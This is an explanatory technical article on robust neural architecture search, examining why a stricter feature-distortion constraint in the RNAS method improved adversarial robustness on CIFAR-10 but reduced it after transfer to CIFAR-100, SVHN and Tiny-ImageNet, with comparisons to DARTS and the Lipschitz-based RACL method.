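# Overfitting in robust architecture search: why a stricter robustness constraint can hurt generalisation to new datasets

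## What is robust architecture search, and what does the overfitting claim say?

Robust architecture search is the automatic design of neural networks that still classify images correctly after an attacker has altered the images. A network's architecture is the set of operations it contains and the connections between them. Its weights are the numbers inside those operations, and training sets their values. Engineers long designed architectures by hand and used algorithms only to set the weights. Architecture search automates the design as well. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies methods by the space of candidate designs, the strategy for exploring that space, and the shortcut for judging a candidate without training it in full. Robust architecture search also optimises for resistance to attack. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*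 (2026) covers recent methods that evolve architectures and score them on accuracy under attack.

Qian, Huang and colleagues described their search method, RNAS, in *Robust Network Architecture Search via Feature Distortion Restraining* (2022). When they demanded more robustness during the search, the resulting architecture became more robust on the dataset they had searched on but less robust on others. They attributed this to overfitting.

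### Attacks, and training against them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that alterations too small for a person to notice could change a network's answer, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. In one figure, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labels every photograph in a set an ostrich after faint changes, though it had labelled the originals correctly. Random noise heavy enough to make images of handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while much fainter adversarial changes left none.

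*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a network correctly assigns an image x to class c, an adversarial example is any valid image z within a distance ε of x that the network assigns to another class. Qian and colleagues measure distance as the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm) and set ε to 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can raise or lower each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

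Eight steps can matter because the attacker may change all the values at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a simple linear model to show that the effect on the output can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even when the largest change to any one input stays fixed.

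They also gave a quick method for finding such images. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each colour value (the gradient) and shifts every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead, recomputing the gradient before each one. After each step, it moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range, which is called projection. PGD20 uses 20 steps.

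The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum nested in a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image drawn from the data 𝒟, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change the attacker is permitted to make. The defender chooses weights to make that loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice a few PGD steps approximate it, followed by an ordinary training step on the perturbed images to update the weights.

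The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with seven PGD steps, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD20. The same kind of network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. The defence therefore lowers clean accuracy, and the network still misclassifies more than half the images under PGD20. Training is also slow, because each weight update needs several extra passes through the network to build the attack.

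A figure such as 45.8% is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, since a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Croce and Hein traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the loss it usually maximises, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. PGD then has no useful direction to follow, and the network looks robust when it isn't. To address this, they developed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the network is confident. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, and Square Attack, which queries the network with altered images and uses no gradients.

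Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and the field largely adopted this proposal. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences. Where PGD20 and AutoAttack disagree about which of two architectures is more robust, the AutoAttack result deserves more weight.

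### How a differentiable search works

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its architecture. Mądry and colleagues point out that, once the attacker's limit is fixed, the lowest worst-case loss that training could reach depends entirely on the architecture. This is the argument for searching over architectures as well.

RNAS builds on differentiable architecture search, or *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018). Earlier methods treated each candidate design as a black box to train, score and usually discard. Two of the best-known searches took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days (days of work for one graphics processor). DARTS took about four, because it makes the choice of design continuous, so gradient descent can adjust it in the same way as it adjusts weights.

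DARTS designs a small block, called a cell, and builds the network by stacking copies of it. A cell is a graph whose nodes are feature maps, the arrays of intermediate values that a layer produces. Each edge carries an operation that transforms the array passing along it. Two nodes receive the outputs of the two preceding cells, four intermediate nodes each add up the transformed arrays from all earlier nodes, and an output node joins the four results together. The cell therefore has seven nodes and 14 edges that need an operation. (Qian and colleagues give six nodes per cell, though their drawings show the same seven.) The search finds a normal cell and a reduction cell together. The reduction cell shrinks the feature maps and appears only twice in the stack.

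Each edge has eight candidates:

- separable convolutions with a 3×3 or a 5×5 filter, which slide a small grid of trained weights across the feature map in an economical form;
- dilated separable convolutions in the same two sizes, which space the filter's points apart so that it covers a wider area;
- 3×3 max pooling and 3×3 average pooling, which replace each value by the maximum or the mean of its neighbourhood and have no weights;
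- the identity, or skip connection, which passes the input on unchanged;
- zero, which means no connection.

Picking one of eight is an all-or-nothing choice, and gradient descent cannot work on those. So during the search DARTS picks none of them. It runs all eight on every edge and blends the results:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

Each operation o on an edge has its own architecture parameter α_o, and the fraction in the formula, called a softmax, turns the eight parameters into shares that add up to one. All the parameters start at zero, so each operation begins with a share of one eighth. If one parameter rises to 1 while the others stay at zero, its share grows to about 28%. The network that contains all these blends is called the supernet. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) notes that it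 is also called the weight-sharing or one-shot model, names that reflect how every candidate architecture in it uses the same weights.

The supernet therefore has two sets of numbers to fit: the ordinary weights w and the architecture parameters α. Liu and colleagues fit them on different images. They split CIFAR-10's training images into two halves of 25,000, a training half for the weights and a validation half for the architecture:

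$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\, \alpha\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

The goal is to find the architecture with the lowest loss on the validation half, given the best possible weights for that architecture on the training half. Solving this exactly would require training the weights to completion every time α changed. DARTS instead alternates single steps for α and w, using the current weights, or the weights one step ahead, to approximate the fully trained ones. Liu and colleagues had no proof that the procedure converges, but found that it did in practice with suitable settings.

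RNAS keeps this scheme, including the equal split, but makes three changes. It trains the weights on adversarial examples, includes attacked images as well as clean ones in the validation loss, and limits how much an attack can change the supernet's internal features.

When the search ends, the blend on each edge is replaced by the single operation with the largest α. Liu and colleagues exclude the zero operation from this choice and keep only the two strongest incoming edges at each intermediate node, which still allows about 10¹⁸ different pairs of cells. They then discard the weights from the search, stack 20 of the finished cells (the supernet had eight) and train this larger network from scratch. The final network therefore has different weights and depth from the one the search optimised, and each remaining edge has one operation instead of a mixture. Liu and colleagues list the mismatch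 between the blend and the final architecture as a possible weakness.

### Why the search happens on one dataset and the use on another

One DARTS run on CIFAR-10 took a day on a single GPU, and training one finished network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, took 12 days. Adversarial training multiplies the time needed for both. Qian and colleagues say that, for this reason, researchers normally search on a small stand-in dataset (the search dataset) and transfer the result to the dataset of interest (the target dataset). Only the design of the cells is transferred. The weights start again from random values and are trained on the target dataset's images. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) and *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) follow the same procedure and use the same three target datasets as Qian and colleagues.

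Four collections of small images come up throughout:

- CIFAR-10, the search dataset, has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, and Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, reserves 10,000 of them for testing.
- CIFAR-100 matches it in image size and number of images but has 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images for each class instead of 5,000.
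- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing by TensorFlow's count.
- Tiny-ImageNet is a cut-down ImageNet with 200 classes at 64×64 pixels, again with 500 training images per class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*.

CIFAR-100 is more similar to CIFAR-10 than SVHN is. Both CIFAR datasets come from the same collection of web images. SVHN has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but shares almost none of its content.

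### The claim, and three things the word could mean

Qian and colleagues searched for architectures on CIFAR-10 under a looser and a stricter cap on feature distortion, the disturbance that an attack causes inside the network. The stricter cap gave the more robust architecture on CIFAR-10. After retraining, however, the architecture from the looser cap was more robust on CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. They suggest that an architecture found under the stricter cap "may overfit the original dataset".

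Most people who have studied statistics would expect the opposite. A model overfits when it has enough freedom to fit the accidents of its data along with the pattern, and the usual remedy is to restrict that freedom. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, name the classical remedies as regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, and early stopping, which ends training before the fit becomes too close. Training for robustness has itself worked as a regulariser. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training of a digit classifier, its error on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A tighter cap on distortion rules out more architectures, so by this reasoning it should reduce overfitting in the search.

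The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because feature distortion depends on images, which in RNAS all come from CIFAR-10, whereas a common penalty on large weights depends only on the weights.

Overfitting usually means that a network's weights fit its training images too closely, so the network does worse on test images from the same dataset. Adversarial training is especially prone to this, where Rice and colleagues call it robust overfitting. Overfitted weights from the search cannot affect results on the target dataset, because the search's weights are not reused. However, the finished network can overfit in the same way when it trains on the target dataset, and its results would then look just like those of a badly chosen architecture.

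An architecture can also overfit the particular images used to select it. The architecture parameters are fitted to data, and Liu and colleagues compare them to hyperparameters, the settings an engineer tunes by hand. To test the effect of splitting the images into halves, they removed the split and fitted both w and α to all the images together. The best cell from one version of this experiment had a test error of 4.16%, against 2.76% for normal DARTS and 3.29% for a cell picked by random search. They suspected that α had overfitted the training data. The split reduces this risk but does not remove it, since α could still overfit the 25,000 validation images. Testing on new CIFAR-10 images would reveal that. The stricter RNAS architecture improved on CIFAR-10, so this kind of overfitting does not fit the reported pattern well.

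Qian and colleagues describe what can be called architecture overfitting, in which an architecture is too closely suited to the features of a whole dataset, such as CIFAR-10's ten classes, small images and centred objects. CIFAR-10's test images can't reveal this because they share these features. Liu and colleagues found a milder, related problem with language models. A cell found on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, transferred less well to the larger WikiText-2 than their image cell did from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. They thought the small size of the search dataset might explain this, and suggested searching directly on the target task to avoid the problem.

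To show that an architecture has overfitted to the search dataset, it must beat another architecture on that dataset but lose to it after both are retrained on a new one. The margin of that loss must be larger than the normal difference between two training runs of the same architecture. A drop in accuracy on the new dataset is not enough, because distinguishing 100 classes is harder than distinguishing ten for any network.

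## How does a robustness constraint steer the search?

A robustness constraint is a limit that the search must stay within while it lowers the loss. RNAS limits how much an attack may disturb the supernet's internal features. RACL, an earlier method, limits how much the network could amplify any change to its input. Both limits can push the architecture parameters α away from the design with the lowest loss. RNAS computes its limit from images in the search dataset, while RACL uses only the operations and their weights.

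### The measurements behind the metric

Qian and colleagues first trained two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both normally and adversarially. They then compared the features of clean images with those of their attacked versions, layer by layer. Distortion grew by about an order of magnitude from the shallow layers to the deep ones, and it was much smaller in the adversarially trained networks. In pictures of VGG16's features, the worst distortion was mostly outside the object in the photograph. They took this as a sign that attacks work by distorting non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but people can't see.

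These measurements vary the weights within a fixed architecture, so they show that adversarial training lowers distortion, but not that architectures with low distortion are more robust. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) has more direct evidence. It measures how much an attack changes the relation between each cell's input and output features in 50 sampled architectures. In the deeper cells, a larger change correlated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

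### From one channel to the whole network

A layer's output is a stack of feature maps, one for each channel. Qian and colleagues compare a channel's map on a clean image with its map on the attacked image by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution q departs from another, p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The vulnerability of channel k in layer l is the average divergence over the images of the dataset 𝒟:

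$$v_{l,k}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(z_{l,k},\,\tilde z_{l,k}\big)$$

Here z is the channel's feature map for the clean image and z̃ its map for the attacked one. The rest is averaging. Layer vulnerability is the mean over the layer's channels. Cell vulnerability f is that mean for the cell's output layer, so distortion inside a cell counts only if it reaches the output. Network vulnerability is the mean over all M cells, of which the supernet has eight:

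$$\mathcal{F}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i$$

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, had already defined a very similar quantity. They averaged over features and layers in the same way but measured each difference as an absolute distance. They used the quantity to train and prune networks of a fixed design, whereas RNAS uses its version to choose the design.

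Suppose a feature map has only two positions, and a clean image puts half of the activity in each. The looser of the two bounds that Qian and colleagues tested, a divergence of 0.0001, lets an attack move 0.7% of the activity from one position to the other. The stricter bound, 0.00001, allows only 0.2%. Small divergences grow with the square of the shift, so a bound ten times tighter permits a shift about a third as large.

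Feature maps are lists of activations, so they must be converted into distributions before a KL divergence between them can be computed. Qian and colleagues do not specify how they did this. The choice affects the size of 𝓕, so a value of H from their work can't be carried over directly to another implementation. The scale on their VGG16 plots starts at about 0.00001, so the stricter bound is at or near the bottom of the range they plotted.

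The deep cells also contribute most to the average, because distortion is largest there. If seven cells each had a vulnerability of 0.00001 and the last had 0.00073, the network would just meet the looser bound, even though the last cell's vulnerability was about seven times that bound.

### Searching under the bound

Qian and colleagues first wrote down a problem with several objectives, in which the search lowers the losses and 𝓕 together. They then turned 𝓕 into a constraint with an upper bound H:

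$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)+L^{adv}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}L^{adv}_{train}(w,\alpha)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{F}(\alpha)\le H$$

The superscript *adv* marks a loss on attacked images.

The search runs for 60 epochs, each one pass through the training half of the images. For the first 15, α stays fixed and only the weights train, because features computed with the random initial weights give little information about which operations are good.

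Each of the remaining epochs has two halves. With 25,000 images in batches of 128, an epoch is about 195 steps. In the first half, the algorithm alternates a step on the weights with a step on α, and α may break the bound. This freedom lets the search look for good architectures in a larger space. In the second half the weights stay fixed, and the algorithm projects α onto the nearest point that satisfies the bound:

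$$\min_{\alpha_p}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\alpha-\alpha_p\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{F}(\alpha_p)\le H$$

The next epoch starts from the projected point α_p. PGD does something similar when it moves a colour value back into its permitted range, but there the range is known in advance and the correction is trivial. Here the edge of the permitted region depends on what the supernet does to attacked images, and no formula describes it. Qian and colleagues solve the problem with a Lagrangian method, which adds the violation of the bound to the objective, multiplied by a number μ. At the solution,

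$$\alpha_p=\alpha-\mu\,\nabla\mathcal{F}(\alpha_p)$$

If α already satisfies the bound H, μ is zero and α doesn't change. Otherwise, the projection moves α in the direction that reduces distortion fastest until it meets the bound. A very large H therefore has no effect. As H shrinks, the projection overrides more of the loss-driven updates to α from the unconstrained half of the epoch.

Anyone trying to reproduce the method will find that the problem statement includes both the clean and the attacked validation loss, but the printed algorithm uses only the attacked loss to update α. Updating α this way would give clean accuracy less influence over the design.

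Other methods replace the bound with a penalty, which adds the robustness measure to the loss with a fixed weight. A penalty favours more robustness at every level, whereas a bound has no effect once α meets it. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty and also calls its method RNAS, but from here on RNAS always means the method of Qian and colleagues. Zhu and Li's penalty compares the supernet's final outputs on clean and altered images and ignores the intermediate features. A coefficient, set to 1.0, fixes the trade-off with accuracy. The version that uses PGD attacks took 4.3 GPU days, and the version that uses random noise took 0.5. AdvRush and DSRNA, two other robust searches, also include their robustness measures in the objective.

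### The set of permitted architectures depends on the data

It is tempting to think of H as a fixed fence around a region of robust architectures. But α alone does not determine 𝓕. Computing it also takes the supernet's current weights w, a set of images 𝒟, and attacks built against that supernet. The permitted set is really

$$\mathcal{A}_H=\{\alpha:\;\mathcal{F}(\alpha;\,w,\,\mathcal{D})\le H\}$$

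Each of these components comes from CIFAR-10. The weights were trained on CIFAR-10 images, and the attacks exploit whatever those weights respond to. Searching on SVHN instead could change whether the same α satisfies the bound with the same H, because digits activate different features from frogs and trucks. The set of architectures that satisfy the bound also changes within a single search, because the weights are updated during the first half of every epoch. An architecture that satisfied the bound at the end of one epoch may therefore violate it in the next.

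A smaller H therefore rules out architectures based on how they behave on CIFAR-10 with weights fitted to that dataset. An architecture can meet the bound whether it resists distortion in general or only distortion of the features that matter for CIFAR-10.

The constraint also applies only to the supernet, so the finished network's vulnerability can exceed H. Qian and colleagues do not report 𝓕 for the finished networks on any dataset, so it is unknown whether the architecture from the stricter search still has less distortion after retraining, even on CIFAR-10.

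The extreme case is H = 0, which Qian and colleagues describe as no distortion in the latent features. A KL divergence is never negative, so an average of zero requires every channel in every cell's output to have the same distribution on the clean and the attacked image. The attack would then have essentially no way to change the network's answer. A perfectly robust and accurate classifier would meet this condition, but so would a network whose output did not depend on its input, which would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 with or without an attack. The zero operation leads directly to such a network, since a cell that outputs zeros cannot pass on a distortion. Madaan and colleagues similarly observe that pruning a feature reduces its vulnerability to zero.

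A supernet can approach H = 0 by favouring the zero operation, and only the validation loss counteracts this. The supernet cannot reach H = 0 that way, because the softmax keeps every operation's share slightly above zero.

### RACL: bounding amplification instead

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, built their constraint on the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a function g it is the smallest λ such that

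$$\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le\lambda\,\|u-v\|\quad\text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } v$$

If the function from image to loss has Lipschitz constant λ_F, an attack of length at most ε can raise the loss by at most λ_F·ε. The expected loss under attack is then at most the expected clean loss plus λ_F·ε, so a smaller constant gives a tighter limit on the damage an attack can do.

Nobody can compute λ_F exactly for a large network, but two rules give an upper limit based on the constants of the network's parts. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of their constants. When a network adds the outputs of two functions, the constant of the sum is at most the sum of their constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the theory, proves both rules.

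RACL applies the product rule to the stack of cells. Write I_k for the k-th of N cells, and let C collect the constants of the final classifier and the loss function, which the search does not change. Then

$$\lambda_F\le C\prod_{k=1}^{N}\lambda(I_k)$$

A disturbance can grow much more in a deeper network. If each cell could stretch it by a factor of 1.5, eight cells could stretch it by a factor of about 26, and twenty cells by a factor of about 3,300.

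Inside a cell, each node adds up blends of operations from earlier nodes, so the addition rule applies. RACL gives each incoming edge a weight β and each operation on it a weight α. The constant for node j is then at most the weighted sum of the operations' own constants λ_o. RACL multiplies these node constants together as well:

$$\lambda_F\le C\prod_{k=1}^{N}\prod_{j}\;\sum_{i<j}\beta^{(i,j)}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\lambda_o$$

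This links the architecture parameters to robustness without using images. The only other values needed are the constants of the candidate operations. Dong and colleagues give them as follows, where S is the stride, the number of positions the window moves at a time (1 in normal cells and 2 in reduction cells).

| Operation | Constant in RACL | Value from other derivations, for a 3×3 window |
|---|---|---|
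| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 |
| Average pooling | S^−0.5, so 1 or 0.71 | At most 1 at stride 1 and 0.67 at stride 2 |
| Max pooling | 1 | 3 at stride 1 and 2 at stride 2 |
| Convolution | Spectral norm of its weight matrix | The same, but hard to obtain from the filter alone |

The average-pooling values in the last column follow from a formula in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020), and they agree well with RACL's. For max pooling, however, Avant and Morgansen (2021) show in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* that the constant is 1 only when the windows do not overlap. A 3×3 window that moves one position at a time covers each value nine times. If that value is the largest in all nine windows, a change to it appears nine times in the output, and the distance grows by a factor of √9 =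 3. They remark that the literature sometimes overlooks this. RACL penalises max pooling no more than the identity, although max pooling's worst case in a normal cell is three times as large.

The spectral norm of a convolution is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. It depends on both the filter's weights and how the filter is applied, as *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) explains. RACL estimates it by power iteration, which applies the operation repeatedly until the most-stretched direction dominates.

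The product over nodes has a more serious flaw, because the nodes of a cell are not simply stacked one after another. Suppose two nodes both read the cell's input, each halves any disturbance, and the cell joins their outputs. RACL's product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true constant of the joined output is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so the supposed upper limit is too low. Luo and colleagues add up the contributions of all paths through the graph, and multiply across blocks only where a single point separates one from the next. Neighbouring DARTS cells have no such point between them, since each cell reads the two before it. RACL's formula is better understood as a score than as a guaranteed limit, though the score does tend to be lower for architectures that amplify disturbances less.

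Even when computed correctly, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be a poor guide to actual robustness, because it assumes that every layer stretches a disturbance by its maximum at once. Avant and Morgansen call such bounds very conservative. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that lower-bound estimates of the network's Lipschitz constant did track robust accuracy in the residual and fully connected networks it covers.

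RACL's constants for convolutions are based on the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the disturbance, but its experiments cap the change to each colour value at 8/255. On a 32×32 colour image, an attack that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has a straight-line length of about 1.74. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that robustness under one measure can carry over to the other.

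### A limit that must hold with a set probability

The simplest constraint would require the product to stay below some target λ*. RACL instead treats α and β as random quantities and learns how uncertain each one is. It draws them from log-normal distributions, whose logarithms follow the normal bell curve. They are always positive, a product of independent ones is again log-normal, and another log-normal approximates a sum of them. The score for the entire network, written λ̄_F, is therefore roughly log-normal too, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ on the logarithmic scale. (This μ has nothing to do with the multiplier in the projection.) The constraint is

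$$\Pr\big[\bar\lambda_F\le\lambda^*\big]\ge\eta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ln\lambda^*-\mu\ge\Phi^{-1}(\eta)\,\sigma$$

where Φ⁻¹(η) is the number of standard deviations below which a share η of a bell curve lies. For η = 0.9 it is 1.28.

If λ* = 10 and σ = 0.5, the median score can be as high as 7.7 when η = 0.7, but no higher than 5.3 when η = 0.9. Lowering λ* or raising η tightens the constraint, and an architecture whose score is less certain needs a lower median to pass. In practice, Dong and colleagues replace σ with σ² to make the problem easier to solve, so η is no longer exactly the stated probability.

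They report how some settings affected the result on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, under a ten-step PGD attack. The setting ρ controls how strongly the solver penalises constraint violations.

| Setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint without the probability model | 84.09 | 48.12 |
| η = 0.9, ρ = 0.0001 | 85.24 | 45.54 |
| η = 0.9, ρ = 0.001 | 83.89 | 53.29 |
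| η = 0.9, ρ = 0.01 | 78.71 | 51.23 |
| η = 0.7, ρ = 0.001 | 82.15 | 51.17 |

Increasing ρ helped up to a point, but at the largest value clean accuracy fell by five points and robust accuracy by two, even on the search dataset. Dong and colleagues report one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be noise. They do not vary λ*, the quantity closest to H, or give its value. They also tested these settings only on CIFAR-10, whereas Qian and colleagues varied H between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹ and tested the results on three datasets. The 2020 experiments therefore cannot show whether a tighter Lipschitz limit harms transfer. Dong and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

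### One edge in numbers

A single edge with three candidate operations shows how a limit changes a design. The example combines RACL's additive score with the projection from RNAS, because RNAS's own measure has no simple formula. Let the candidates be zero, identity and a convolution with spectral norm 2, so their constants are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the free half of an epoch has produced α values of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The softmax turns these into shares of 23%, 35% and 42%, and the edge's score is

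$$0.23\times 0+0.35\times 1+0.42\times 2\approx 1.19$$

Now impose a limit and move α to the nearest point that satisfies it.

| Limit on the score | α after projection (zero, identity, convolution) | Shares | Strongest operation other than zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0.40, 0.60 | 23%, 35%, 42% | Convolution |
| 1.1 | 0.13, 0.42, 0.45 | 27%, 36%, 37% | Convolution |
| 1.0 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 32%, 36%, 32% | Identity |

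Almost all the weight that the convolution loses goes to the zero operation, and the identity's share hardly changes. DARTS still picks the identity at the tighter limit, because it excludes zero when choosing the final operation. A shift of ten percentage points within the blend therefore replaces a trained filter with a plain copy of the input. The final choice also partly reverses the effect of the projection, because the supernet met the limit largely through the weight on zero, while the finished edge contains only the identity and has a score of exactly 1.

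The constant of 2 came from weights trained on one dataset. If training on another dataset gave the same convolution a constant of 1.5, the original blend would score 0.98 and satisfy even the tighter limit without projection, so the edge would keep its convolution. In RNAS, the measurement also uses the images directly, so the search dataset affects the outcome on each edge through both the weights and the images.

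## What happened when the constraint was tightened tenfold?

Qian and colleagues ran their search on CIFAR-10 under two values of the bound H. The looser bound, 0.0001, produced an architecture called RNAS-H, and the stricter one, 0.00001, produced RNAS-L. (The letters stand for a high and a low bound, not for high and low robustness.) Under AutoAttack, RNAS-L was 1.8 percentage points more robust than RNAS-H on CIFAR-10, but 0.9 to 1.4 points less robust on the three datasets they transferred both designs to. This reversal is clear in the published numbers, but it is less certain that it would recur if someone repeated the experiment.

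### How they compared the two architectures

For each dataset, they stacked 20 cells and trained the network from random weights for 600 epochs. They attacked every training image with seven PGD steps of 2/255, limiting the total perturbation to the usual 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1. They give no separate settings for the target datasets.

Other groups train for much less time and use a separate learning rate for SVHN. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* and *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) both used 200 epochs, with a starting learning rate of 0.1 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.01 on SVHN. On Tiny-ImageNet, *AdvRush* used 90 epochs. Training length matters because long adversarial training can itself lower robust accuracy.

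Qian and colleagues then measured accuracy under five attacks: FGSM (the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues), PGD20, PGD100, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a change that is small and fools the network, using a constant c to balance the two aims. They ran it for 100 steps with c = 0.5.

### The reversal

All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

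| Searched on | Retrained on | AutoAttack, RNAS-H | AutoAttack, RNAS-L | PGD20, RNAS-H | PGD20, RNAS-L | Clean, RNAS-H | Clean, RNAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 50.54 | 52.34 | 53.48 | 54.85 | 84.13 | 85.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 28.29 | 27.37 | 32.05 | 31.11 | 59.80 | 60.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 77.26 | 75.89 | 91.46 | 89.67 | 94.58 | 93.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 24.22 | 23.02 | 26.84 | 24.04 | 45.92 | 44.82 |
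| Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 24.82 | 25.74 | 26.92 | 27.34 | 45.92 | 47.62 |

On CIFAR-10, the stricter architecture, RNAS-L, withstands AutoAttack on 180 more images out of 10,000 than RNAS-H does, but on CIFAR-100 it withstands the attack on 92 fewer. RNAS-H does better against all five attacks on all three transfers, so its advantage there does not depend on the choice of attack. However, RNAS-H is also the larger network, with 3.5 million weights to RNAS-L's 3.2 million, and this difference might be a simpler explanation than overfitting.

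Clean accuracy follows a different pattern. On CIFAR-100, RNAS-L classifies slightly more clean images correctly than RNAS-H and is still less robust, so its weakness there is specific to attacked images. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet it loses clean accuracy as well. A network that misclassifies an image before the attack can't get credit for defending it, and this accounts for about 40% of the robustness gap on SVHN and about half of it on Tiny-ImageNet. (The calculation assumes that RNAS-L would otherwise have defended the same share of its correctly classified images as RNAS-H.)

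The last row of the table shows what happened when Qian and colleagues searched on Tiny-ImageNet itself. The stricter design was again the more robust. Moving the search from CIFAR-10 to Tiny-ImageNet raised the stricter design's AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points, from 23.02% to 25.74%, but raised the looser design's by only 0.6 points. Architecture overfitting would produce this pattern, because an architecture fitted more tightly to its search dataset can lose more accuracy on a different one. If the stricter bound led to generally weak architectures, the strict search would not have done well on Tiny-ImageNet even when it used that dataset's images.

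Qian and colleagues did not run the reverse test, retraining the two Tiny-ImageNet architectures on CIFAR-10. If the one found under the stricter constraint did worse there, the case for overfitting would be much stronger. RNAS-H also has the same clean accuracy, 45.92%, whether the search ran on CIFAR-10 or on Tiny-ImageNet, although these should be two different architectures. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

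They also trained both CIFAR-10 designs without attacks. Under FGSM, RNAS-L had 65.32% accuracy and RNAS-H had 63.23%, and they take this as evidence that the architectures are naturally robust. But FGSM is a weak test for networks trained this way. Mok and colleagues note that the accuracy of such networks falls to nearly zero under PGD.

### Six orders of magnitude

Testing two values of H can't show where the effect begins, so Qian and colleagues also varied H from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁷. In the earlier example of a feature map with two equally active positions, an attack could move at most 21% of the activity at H = 10⁻¹ and 0.02% at H = 10⁻⁷. They searched on CIFAR-10 and retrained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, leaving out Tiny-ImageNet. They plotted the results without listing the values, so only the shape of the curves is usable.

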